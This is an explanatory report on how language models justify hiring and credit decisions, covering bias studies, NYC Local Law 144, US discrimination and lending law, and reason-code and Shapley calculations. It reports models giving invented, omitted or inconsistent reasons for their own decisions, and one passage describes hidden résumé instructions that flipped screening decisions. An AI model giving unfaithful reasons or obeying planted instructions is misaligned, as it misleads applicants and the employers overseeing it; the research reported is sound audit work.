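Most experiments on language models and credit measure only the decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave eight models real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The experiment did not examine the reasons a model would give a rejected applicant.

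Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 loan applications that real lenders had denied, all from minority neighbourhoods in five US states. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Three of the models denied the original version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

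The researchers then compared the stated reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions. The applicant's finances were identical, so the reasons should have been too, but the models usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. In the New York comparison, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 2.46 reasons for one version and 2.27 for the other. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in denials, so an audit of approval rates alone would not have shown that it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons by state and ethnic group.

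A difference of a fifth of a reason is small for any one applicant, but it shows that the neighbourhood affected the explanation as well as the decision, even though none of the standard reasons mentions neighbourhoods. Instructions against bias did not reliably help. Across the models, they widened the gap in the use of "other", a reason that gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of lending from 2018 to 2021 in which human lenders also gave "other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable white applicants.

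The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly. The lenders could see credit and employment histories and the models could not, so this mismatch is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. But a model that cites credit history after reading this prompt, as Lakemont's model did with Victor, has invented that reason.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared models' descriptions of how loan factors affect their estimates with the factors' measured effects. Three small open models estimated the chance that borrowers would repay loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For 250 loans, the researchers calculated each factor's contribution with SHAP, a method that replaces factors with typical values in many combinations and averages the resulting changes in the estimate. In all three models' answers, a higher debt-to-income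 ratio made repayment less likely, but high ratios raised the estimate of one model, Gemma-2-9B. The models answered a general question about the ratio, so this is evidence about how well they describe their own policy, not about the reasons they give for a particular loan.

In other credit studies, a conventional scoring model makes the decision and a language model only writes the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at identifying the factors that most affected the scoring model's decisions unless the prompt included that information. Even including it may not be enough. In a worked case from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the prompt listed each factor's measured effect, but the language model omitted loan size, which had by far the largest effect, and reversed the direction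 of three of the four factors it named. By contrast, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a denial letter in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every value, direction and ranking right.

Researchers have studied credit decisions more than the explanations given for them. The evidence on explanations comes mostly from small models and isolated examples, and it does not show how often a leading model would give a rejected borrower the wrong reason.

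### Checking a rationale against the résumé

A recruiter who doubts a rationale will probably compare it with the résumé. Roy and colleagues included this check in their November 2026 audit of hiring systems. They took job descriptions for 14 roles from public recruitment material and had a language model write a résumé for each with exactly the required qualifications. They then made variants by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, for 210 résumés in all. Four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, assessed each résumé 20 times.

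The checklist format should be the easiest to verify, but it was not always accurate. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a résumé, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the missing evidence 87% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 only 26% of the time. A checklist may therefore credit a candidate with skills that the résumé does not show.

Roy and colleagues also tried to manipulate the models with instructions from unauthorised employees or text hidden in résumés. In all 93 cases where the manipulation reversed the decision, the justification had a new problem, such as contradicting the decision or the résumé. When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. In one reversal, the model shortlisted a candidate it had previously rejected and changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met". The résumé had not changed, so comparing it with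 the rationale would reveal the problem.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal reasoning. Joan's rationale would pass because what it says about PayLine is true. The check can catch an invented qualification or credit history but not an employment gap that the rationale omits.

### Different explanations for the same decision

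Two applicants can receive the same decision but very different explanations. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and five models only had to explain it. This design isolates differences in the explanations, but it cannot test faithfulness because the models were not explaining their own decisions.

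The paired explanations differed by an average of 30 words, and all eight measures of length, tone, certainty and style showed highly significant differences. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the test only measured whether the typical difference was above zero, regardless of which group received the longer or warmer text. Two texts about different people will almost always differ somewhat. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

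Veldanda also reports which groups received longer explanations or more reasons, and most of the differences are small. Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but that comparison used only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were 2 words shorter than those for white people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

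The choice of model made a larger difference. Paired explanations from Qwen3 32B differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. That is a problem for an employer even if neither group consistently gets the shorter explanation. Veldanda told Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B to give everyone equally detailed explanations, but this did not significantly reduce the differences in length or style.

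### What invented applicants can show about a real system

Changing one fact in a file gives strong evidence about cause. If only the name changes and the decision consistently changes with it, the name influenced that model under that prompt. Real decisions give less clear evidence because applicants differ in many ways at once.

The result is much harder to carry over to another system. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a page about company culture could create a gap, and that asking for reasoning could remove it. Even the direction of the gap varies between studies. Arcuschin and colleagues found loan decisions that favoured minority applicants, while Bowen and colleagues found the opposite. Roy and colleagues tested Indian surnames associated with different castes and found no significant overall effect. The studies used different models, prompts and signals, any of which could explain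 the disagreement. Carrow could not use any of these studies to predict how its own screening model treats names.

Names are an imprecise signal of race because they can also suggest class or nationality. The résumé tests were also simpler than real hiring, since Karvonen and Marks generally left out detailed job descriptions and Arcuschin and colleagues tested only software engineering. These experiments used older or openly available models rather than the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so their percentages may not apply to a system an employer buys now.

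Most of the experiments vary race, gender or religion, so they provide little evidence about how often a model leaves out an ordinary influence such as Joan's employment gap. But a model that never mentioned race or gender in the 63 cases where they changed its decision could presumably leave out an employment gap too.

### Which failures matter most

The evidence for unequal detail is weaker than for the other failures, at least as a consistent disadvantage for particular groups. It still matters when two applicants have the same file and only one learns what to work on.

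Invention can do more harm. Victor might spend months paying down debt, and Lakemont's model would still refuse him.

Omission is probably the most serious failure in a written reason. In hiring, it is the failure with the best evidence, and a reviewer cannot detect it by comparing the rationale with the file. It can also make a true reason useless. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing that has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars the family, but Gemma-4-12B's explanation included only the excess assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be refused because of the home.

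The study covered 20 models and seven sets of rules for US benefits and computer access. Unlike a language model's own decisions, these rules allow an exact calculation of what would reverse a denial. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered one true reason, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the denial. The strongest commercial models did much better. They cited enough facts for some change to reverse the denial in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons, but the average was 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking 14 open models for every rule that caused the denial raised their rates by 14 to 61 percentage points.

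Arunkumar V also had language models review the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the reviewers gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations and could barely distinguish useful ones from useless ones. Asking whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved worked better. On that question, the best reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time.

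## Local Law 144 and the records of hiring decisions in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the best-known American law on hiring software, makes employers test their screening tools for bias and tell candidates about them. It does not make them give anyone a reason for a rejection, so an employer could commit every failure described so far without breaking it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Reasons still matter in New York because an employer that gives a false one can lose a lawsuit under older anti-discrimination laws.

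### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". Such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to issue a "simplified output", such as a score, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment. DCWP's 2023 rule narrows the last phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
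- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Carrow's instruction to advance candidates "at 70 or above" probably brings its tool within the law, because a recruiter who follows it gives the score more weight than anything else. If Carrow instead told recruiters to weigh the score equally with a cover letter and a spreadsheet test, the score would no longer outweigh the other criteria, and the tool would fall outside the law even if a low score still got most candidates rejected. The New York Civil Liberties Union objected to this part of the draft rule, arguing that it was narrower than the law's intent (NYCLU, 2023).

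An outsider also cannot easily check how much weight a recruiter gave a score. The recruiter's note on Joan, "Agree, PayLine too long ago", does not show whether the recruiter would ever have overruled a score of 58.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains that the law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, and remote jobs attached to one. Only candidates who live in the city must receive a notice. Suppose that Joan lives in Queens and applied to Carrow's New York office. She must receive a notice, but a candidate for the same job who lives in New Jersey need not.

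### Whether the law covers a model that writes prose

A language model can give a recruiter a paragraph instead of a number. The rule implementing Local Law 144 defines a "simplified output" as a prediction or classification, which may take the form of a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The definition excludes the output of software that only translates or transcribes existing text.

Under that definition, the law can still apply to a judgment written as a sentence. "I would not interview this candidate" is a recommendation. "Lacks recent hands-on experience with PayLine" is probably covered too, since the rule's examples of tags include assigning a skill or trait to a candidate.

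It is harder to say whether the law covers a tool that writes neutral summaries. Suppose Carrow's model wrote only "Nine years of payroll work. Last used PayLine four years ago. Fourteen-month gap in employment." This predicts nothing and puts Joan in no category, so Carrow could argue that the law does not apply. Yet the model chose the three facts that the recruiter would see first, and that choice may decide the outcome. DCWP's answers date from June 2023 and do not address such tools. If the law did cover one, an auditor would have no scores to compare and would have to count whom the recruiters advanced after reading the summaries, so the audit would measure the recruiters and the model together.

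An employer might also argue that a language model falls outside the rule's definition of artificial intelligence, but this argument looks weak. The definition requires a computer to set the importance of the inputs, at least in part, to make its predictions more accurate. The employer could point out that training makes a language model better at predicting text, not at predicting who will be a good payroll clerk. However, the parameters set in training also produce the score.

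### What the employer must produce

An employer with a covered tool has four things to produce.

| Item | When | What Joan could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit by an independent auditor | No more than a year before use | Only what appears in the public summary |
| Summary of the audit on the employer's website, with the date the employer began using the tool | Before use | How candidates of each sex and racial or ethnic group fared |
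| Notice to candidates who live in the city | At least 10 business days before use | That Carrow uses such a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses |
| Information about data | Within 30 days of a written request, unless the website already gives it | What type of data Carrow collects for the tool, where the data come from, and its retention policy |

None of these gives a reason for rejecting Joan. The audit and its summary describe groups of candidates. Carrow must give the notice before the tool assesses her, so the notice cannot contain the result, and DCWP lets employers post one general notice on the employment section of their website without naming any position. If Joan writes to ask about data, Carrow can answer that it collects résumés from candidates and keeps them for two years. It does not have to send her the 58 or the sentence about PayLine.

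The penalties are modest for a large employer. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day an employer uses a tool in breach of the law is a separate violation, so thirty days with an unaudited tool would cost at most $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000. Each failure to give a required notice is also a separate violation.

### The audit's arithmetic

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 500 men and 130 of 500 women:

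selection rate for men = 200 / 500 = 0.40

selection rate for women = 130 / 500 = 0.26

impact ratio for women = 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65

Federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP states that the law requires no specific action in response to the audit results. The law therefore does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.65, though doing so may violate anti-discrimination laws.

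If the tool had advanced women at the men's rate, 200 of them would have gone forward instead of 130, a shortfall of 70. But the ratio doesn't show which of the 370 women it turned down make up that shortfall, or what counted against them. The tool may have marked down applicants with employment gaps, and more of the women may have had one. Or it may have marked down applicants who hadn't used PayLine recently, and fewer of the women may have done so. Either could produce a ratio of 0.65.

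A good ratio is no more informative than a bad one about why a particular candidate was rejected. If men and women had employment gaps equally often, a tool that rejected everyone with a gap could have a ratio of 1.00. The auditor also doesn't need to read the rationales. If Carrow shuffled them at random among the rejected candidates, every number in the audit would stay the same.

For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. If the median were 55, Joan's 58 would count as a success, although Carrow interviews nobody below 70. DCWP's codified rules give the example of a tool that scores "culture fit". Of 20 white men, 7 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47. Those figures don't show how the tool assessed culture fit, or why the other 13 white men scored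 lower.

The audit only has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, so it might not reveal a penalty for age or disability. It might also leave out Carrow's applicants, because an employer new to a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if those employers were filling different kinds of jobs. This is a particular weakness with language models, since gaps between groups can depend on the employer's prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found.

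### How employers and the city have applied the law

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) was an early check on compliance with the law. Student investigators looked at 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting those numbers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit broke the law, has no such tool, or gives the tool's output too little weight to be covered.

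The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Relying on complaints was always unlikely to work well, because DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and a candidate who received no notice will rarely know either.

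DCWP has committed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City Council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

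The duties appear unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still referred only to the rule that took effect in 2023. An employer that hears of a 2026 amendment should confirm it on that page before changing its notices or audits.

### What a false reason can prove in court

Before they had AI, employers often recorded no real reason for rejecting an applicant. In a public comment in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a man named Tim argued that someone who scans a CV for ten seconds and rejects it leaves no record of why, whereas an employer who uses a test can at least point to a low score. He has a point about the scan, but a language model writes down a plausible reason that may not be the real one, and the employer may have to defend it in court.

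No general federal law requires a private employer to tell a rejected candidate why. The employer needs a reason once the candidate sues for discrimination. Where there is no direct evidence of bias, federal courts usually follow three steps that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

1. The candidate shows facts that suggest discrimination, typically that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and went on looking or chose someone outside the group.
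2. The employer states a legitimate reason and offers evidence of it.
3. The candidate tries to show that this reason is a *pretext*, meaning a false reason that covers for discrimination.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff has made an initial (prima facie) case of discrimination, evidence that the employer's explanation is false may be enough for a jury to infer discrimination. The company dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, and said that he had kept poor attendance records. Reeves offered evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager had made insulting remarks about his age. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because it saw too little evidence that age was the motive. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. It reasoned that the employer is in the best position to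 know its actual reason, so a false explanation suggests that it is hiding that reason.

The inference is optional, and the Court allowed for exceptions. For example, an employer can still win if the record conclusively shows a different, lawful reason for the decision. Courts also treat changing explanations as evidence of pretext, since an employer that knows why it rejected someone should be able to give the same reason each time.

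New York City's Human Rights Law is more favorable to candidates. In *Bennett v. Health Management Systems* (2011), a state appeals court held that a case under that law should almost always go to a jury if there is some evidence that a stated reason is "false, misleading, or incomplete". The word "incomplete" matters for language models because omission is their best-documented failure in hiring.

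### When a test contradicts the stored reason

Suppose Joan is 56 and sues Carrow for age discrimination. Carrow's lawyers cite the reason recorded in her file, that her PayLine experience was too old. Joan's expert then obtains the model and prompt and reruns her application several times, changing one fact each time.

| Change to Joan's application | Score (70 needed) |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Recent PayLine experience | 63 |
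| No employment gap | 74 |
| A graduation date that suggests she is 36 | 58 |

The PayLine result undermines Carrow's answer. Joan would have missed the interview even with recent PayLine experience, so the lack of it does not explain her rejection. Her lawyers would argue that, under *Reeves*, the jury may infer that Carrow is hiding the real reason.

The other two results support Carrow's best reply, which is that Joan lost the interview because of her employment gap and her age made no difference. But to use this reply, Carrow must abandon the reason in its file. Joan's lawyers can point to the recruiter's note about PayLine, the letter about candidates who "more closely matched our needs", the menu entry "Not qualified: skills", and now the employment gap, and argue that Carrow has given a shifting explanation.

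The reply also lets Joan argue that penalising employment gaps has a *disparate impact* on women, meaning that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, if women have long gaps more often than men. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that motive is irrelevant to such a claim. If Joan proves the impact, Carrow must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. A company that believed its model's rationale would have prepared to defend the PayLine requirement and might have no evidence about gaps.

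Carrow could argue instead that its recruiter sincerely believed the PayLine reason. Many federal courts accept an honest belief even when it was mistaken. That defence fits if the recruiter read the résumé and made up her own mind, but it is much weaker if the decision rested on the 58 and she only agreed with the sentence underneath.

The inference of discrimination in *Reeves* depends on an employer that knows its reason and conceals it, whereas Carrow never knew why its model scored Joan as it did. A jury might see an innocent mistake, or it might think that a company should not give a reason under its own name without checking it. The main rulings so far in the lawsuit against Workday, the largest US test of AI screening, concern who is liable and who holds the evidence, so they offer little guidance on this point.

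Carrow could easily make its position worse by asking the model to explain the score again after Joan complains. The new explanation may differ from the stored one, and Carrow would then have another version to account for.

### How long the file must last

Federal regulations require private employers covered by the main employment discrimination law to keep any hiring record they make, including applications from people they rejected, for one year after the record was made or the decision was taken, whichever is later. Once a candidate files a charge of discrimination, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case is over. The regulations under the federal age discrimination law also require employers to keep résumés and records of refusals to hire for one year.

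These rules do not require an employer to write down a reason, but they apply to any reason it does write down. Carrow must therefore keep Joan's score, the model's sentence and the recruiter's note, whether or not the sentence is faithful. It is less clear whether the rules cover a rationale that appeared on a recruiter's screen but that nobody saved. Carrow would be wise to save it anyway, since the recruiter's "Agree" makes little sense without the sentence it refers to.

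A one-year retention period may also be too short to protect Carrow. Candidates have three years to sue under the city's Human Rights Law, and California sets a longer retention period for the jobs in Los Angeles. CDF Labor Law warns that keeping only application forms is not enough, and that a court or agency may infer adverse impact if an employer has not kept the data that would show it.

### Who holds the evidence: the Workday case

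In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. The federal court in San Francisco has not decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. A June 2026 ruling also let claims under California law proceed, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse the larger classes the plaintiffs want. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

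The most important rulings for an employer's records concern who must produce which evidence. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the court also let Workday withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In July the court added that Workday did not possess the applicant data either, because the data is in customer accounts that Workday may not freely open. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, concludes that an employer needs its own evidence that its screening is fair. If Joan sued, the request for her file would probably go to Carrow.

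The court has also distinguished what Workday's AI does from screening on criteria that an employer chose. It compared such screening to an employer sorting applicants in a spreadsheet, for which nobody would blame the spreadsheet's maker. An unfaithful rationale could mislead people about who is responsible. Carrow wrote the PayLine requirement, but the model penalized Joan's gap. The rationale for rejecting her mentions only the requirement, so anyone who believed it would attribute the rejection to Carrow's criteria alone.

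To stay in the age group, each person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. In its November filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, but they suggest that an applicant without access to the employer's records may be unable to prove that a tool assessed her at all.

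### Whether applicants can see their scores: the Eightfold case

A second lawsuit could give applicants some of that access. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. They allege that Eightfold compiles data about applicants from online sources, including social media, and that its assessments are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the applicants complain that they had no chance to correct mistakes.

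The case is now in federal court. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the Act does not cover software that employers use internally to analyse information from candidates, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said in 2024 that the Act covered algorithmic scores used in hiring, as the applicants argue, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, according to Built In.

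ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that if such scores are consumer reports, employers will have to tell candidates that they obtain them and notify candidates before and after rejecting them based on one. The Act would also entitle candidates to a copy of the report before the employer acts on it, which would help someone whose report contained a wrong date or another person's work history. Joan would see the 58, and perhaps the sentence about PayLine, but her dates are correct and she would find no factual error to dispute.

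## The duty to state the actual reasons for denying credit in the United States

Lakemont has to tell Victor why it refused his loan, although Carrow does not have to tell Joan why it rejected her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, has required lenders to give reasons since Congress amended it in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes Congress as explaining at the time that people gain little from learning only that they did not meet a lender's standards. A specific reason, such as a recent change of job or too much existing debt, is more useful to them. A lender that must name its reasons also finds it harder to hide discrimination.

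Regulation B implements the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes it with official comments that interpret each provision. Its wording matters when lenders use language models because they must state the actual reasons for a refusal and may not substitute a good reason that played no part in the decision.

### What Lakemont must tell Victor

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives Lakemont 30 days from receiving Victor's completed application to notify him of its decision. If Lakemont refuses the loan, it must notify him in writing and include either the specific reasons or a statement that he can request them. He then has 60 days to ask, and Lakemont has 30 days to answer.

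The lender must give specific reasons, and these must include the *principal reasons*, meaning the main factors behind the decision. It cannot simply refer to its internal policies or tell an applicant that he failed to reach a qualifying score. The letter Carrow sent Joan, which said other candidates "more closely matched our needs", would therefore be unlawful as the only explanation for refusing a loan.

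Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is the most important requirement for accuracy. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but lenders usually give no more than four because, according to the comments, a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must name the real factor even if the applicant does not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The comments give the age of a car as an example. A lender cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason if it had enough information to decide.

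Giving reasons only on request is riskier with a language model than with a scorecard. Lakemont could notify Victor on day 30, receive his request on day 90 and answer on day 120. If it had stored no reasons, an employee might ask the model for new ones, which might not be the reasons for the original decision. Lakemont should record its reasons when it makes the decision, even if it sends them later.

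### The separate notice about credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender bases a refusal even partly on a credit report. The lender must identify the company that supplied the report and explain that this company did not make the decision. It must also tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. Under the statutory definition given in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), these are all the relevant elements that hurt that person's score, listed in order of importance. The list generally stops at four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The FCRA's notice duties also apply to employers, landlords and insurers that act on a consumer report,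 whereas ECOA's apply only to creditors.

The key factors behind a credit score may not explain the lender's decision. Suppose Lakemont had bought a credit score for Victor, and high card balances were the main factor that lowered it. The FCRA would require Lakemont to disclose that factor, but if Lakemont refused him for some other reason, ECOA would require it to state that reason too. The CFPB's comments state explicitly that a list of key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

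If information from an outside source other than a credit reporting company contributes to a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant that he has 60 days to ask in writing for the reasons, according to a summary on regalert.today. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history, where the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained it. A prompt can easily obscure the source, because it puts facts from the applicant, a credit report and a data vendor into one block of text. The lender therefore needs to record where each fact came from.

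### Reasons from a score and reasons from a person

Regulation B's comments distinguish between scoring systems and human judgment, and they cover several combinations of the two:

| How the lender refused the loan | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed a scoring system | The factors in the score |
| A person assessed the file and refused | The facts in the file that the person actually reviewed |
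| The applicant passed the score, but a person then refused | The facts the person reviewed, even if the score also used them |
| The score was borderline, and a person then refused | Both the score and the person's review |
| A rule required automatic refusal, for example after a bankruptcy | The fact that triggered the rule |

When a lender uses a scoring system, the comments come close to requiring a faithful rationale. The lender can cite only factors that the system scored, and it must cite every factor that was a principal reason for the denial, though it can omit minor ones.

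The comment on human judgment is looser. It requires the reasons to relate to facts that the decision-maker actually reviewed, and does not repeat the ban on leaving out a principal reason. The general duty to disclose the principal reasons still applies, but a lender would probably prefer to defend a language model's rationale under this comment.

### Calculating reasons from a scorecard

With a scorecard, a lender can calculate its reasons. A *reason code* is a standard phrase for one factor that lowered an applicant's score, chosen by a fixed calculation. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with those of a reference applicant:

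points lost on a factor = reference applicant's points − applicant's points

It then ranks the factors by points lost and reports those at the top.

Suppose Lakemont had used a four-factor scorecard for Victor instead of a language model. He scores 170 points and needs 200.

| Factor | Victor | Average of applicants who barely passed | Average of all applicants | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
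| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | 50 | 42 | 60 |
| Credit history | 55 | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 45 | 51 | 52 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 41 | 46 | 80 |
| **Total** | **170** | **202** | **215** | **300** |

The comments accept the first two averages as references. They produce different rankings:

| Factor | Points lost against those who barely passed | Points lost against all applicants | Points lost against the maximum |
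|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| Credit history | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 1 | 6 | 40 |

If Lakemont gives two reasons, comparing Victor with applicants who barely passed produces "debt-to-income ratio" and "loan-to-value ratio", while comparing him with all applicants produces "credit history" and "debt-to-income ratio". The rankings differ because, in this example, applicants who barely pass tend to have weak credit histories and make up for them with low debts. Compared with them, Victor has a normal credit history but high debts.

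Both letters would be accurate, and Regulation B permits either. It also permits other methods whose results are substantially similar to those of either accepted method. Comparing with the maximum would be hard to defend here, because it ranks time in the current job second and both accepted methods rank it last.

Victor may not learn how to get the loan even from an accurate reason code. If he raised his debt-ratio points from 30 to 50, which is typical of applicants who barely passed, his total score would be 190 and Lakemont would still refuse him. Regulation B requires Lakemont to give its reasons for refusing him, but not to advise him on a future application.

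### Shapley values for more complex models

A scorecard adds up points, so a high debt ratio costs the same number of points whatever else is in the file. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a borrower will default:

| Debt ratio | Credit history | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 4% |
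| High | Typical | 7% |
| Typical | Short | 6% |
| High | Short | 15% |

An applicant with both problems has an estimated chance of 15%, 11 percentage points above the reference applicant in the first row. Those 11 points can be divided between the two factors by starting with the reference applicant and changing one factor at a time. Changing the debt ratio first adds 3 points, but changing it after the credit history adds 9.

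The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is a factor's average increase over every possible order of adding the factors. It is (3 + 9) / 2 = 6 points for the debt ratio and (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points for credit history. The two values add up to the full 11 points.

For a model with n factors, let v(S) be its output when the factors in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The Shapley value of factor i is

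φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not include i. The second bracket is the change in output when factor i takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

On a scorecard, the second bracket is the same for every S, so the formula gives the same points lost as the simpler method. Like that method, it depends on the choice of reference applicant. If the reference applicant already had a short credit history, the baseline would be 6%, the debt ratio would account for the entire increase of 9 percentage points, and credit history would account for none of it.

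The calculation requires much more computation as the number of factors grows. With 20 factors there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so lenders use approximations such as SHAP, the method AlMarri and colleagues applied to language models. Some combinations may also describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 25-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. The model's output for such a person may mean little, but the average still includes it.

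FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) describes how lenders can validate an explanation technique in the setting where they plan to use it. This validation is sensible because the Shapley formula does not determine which reference to use, and an approximation of a Shapley value may be inaccurate. But a Shapley value is at least calculated from the model's behaviour, and another analyst with the same model and reference can check it.

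### Putting a language model in the scorecard's place

Regulation B's categories do not fit a language model neatly. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically". Such a system can qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it also rests on data about past applicants and accepted statistical methods, and any system that does not qualify is "judgmental".

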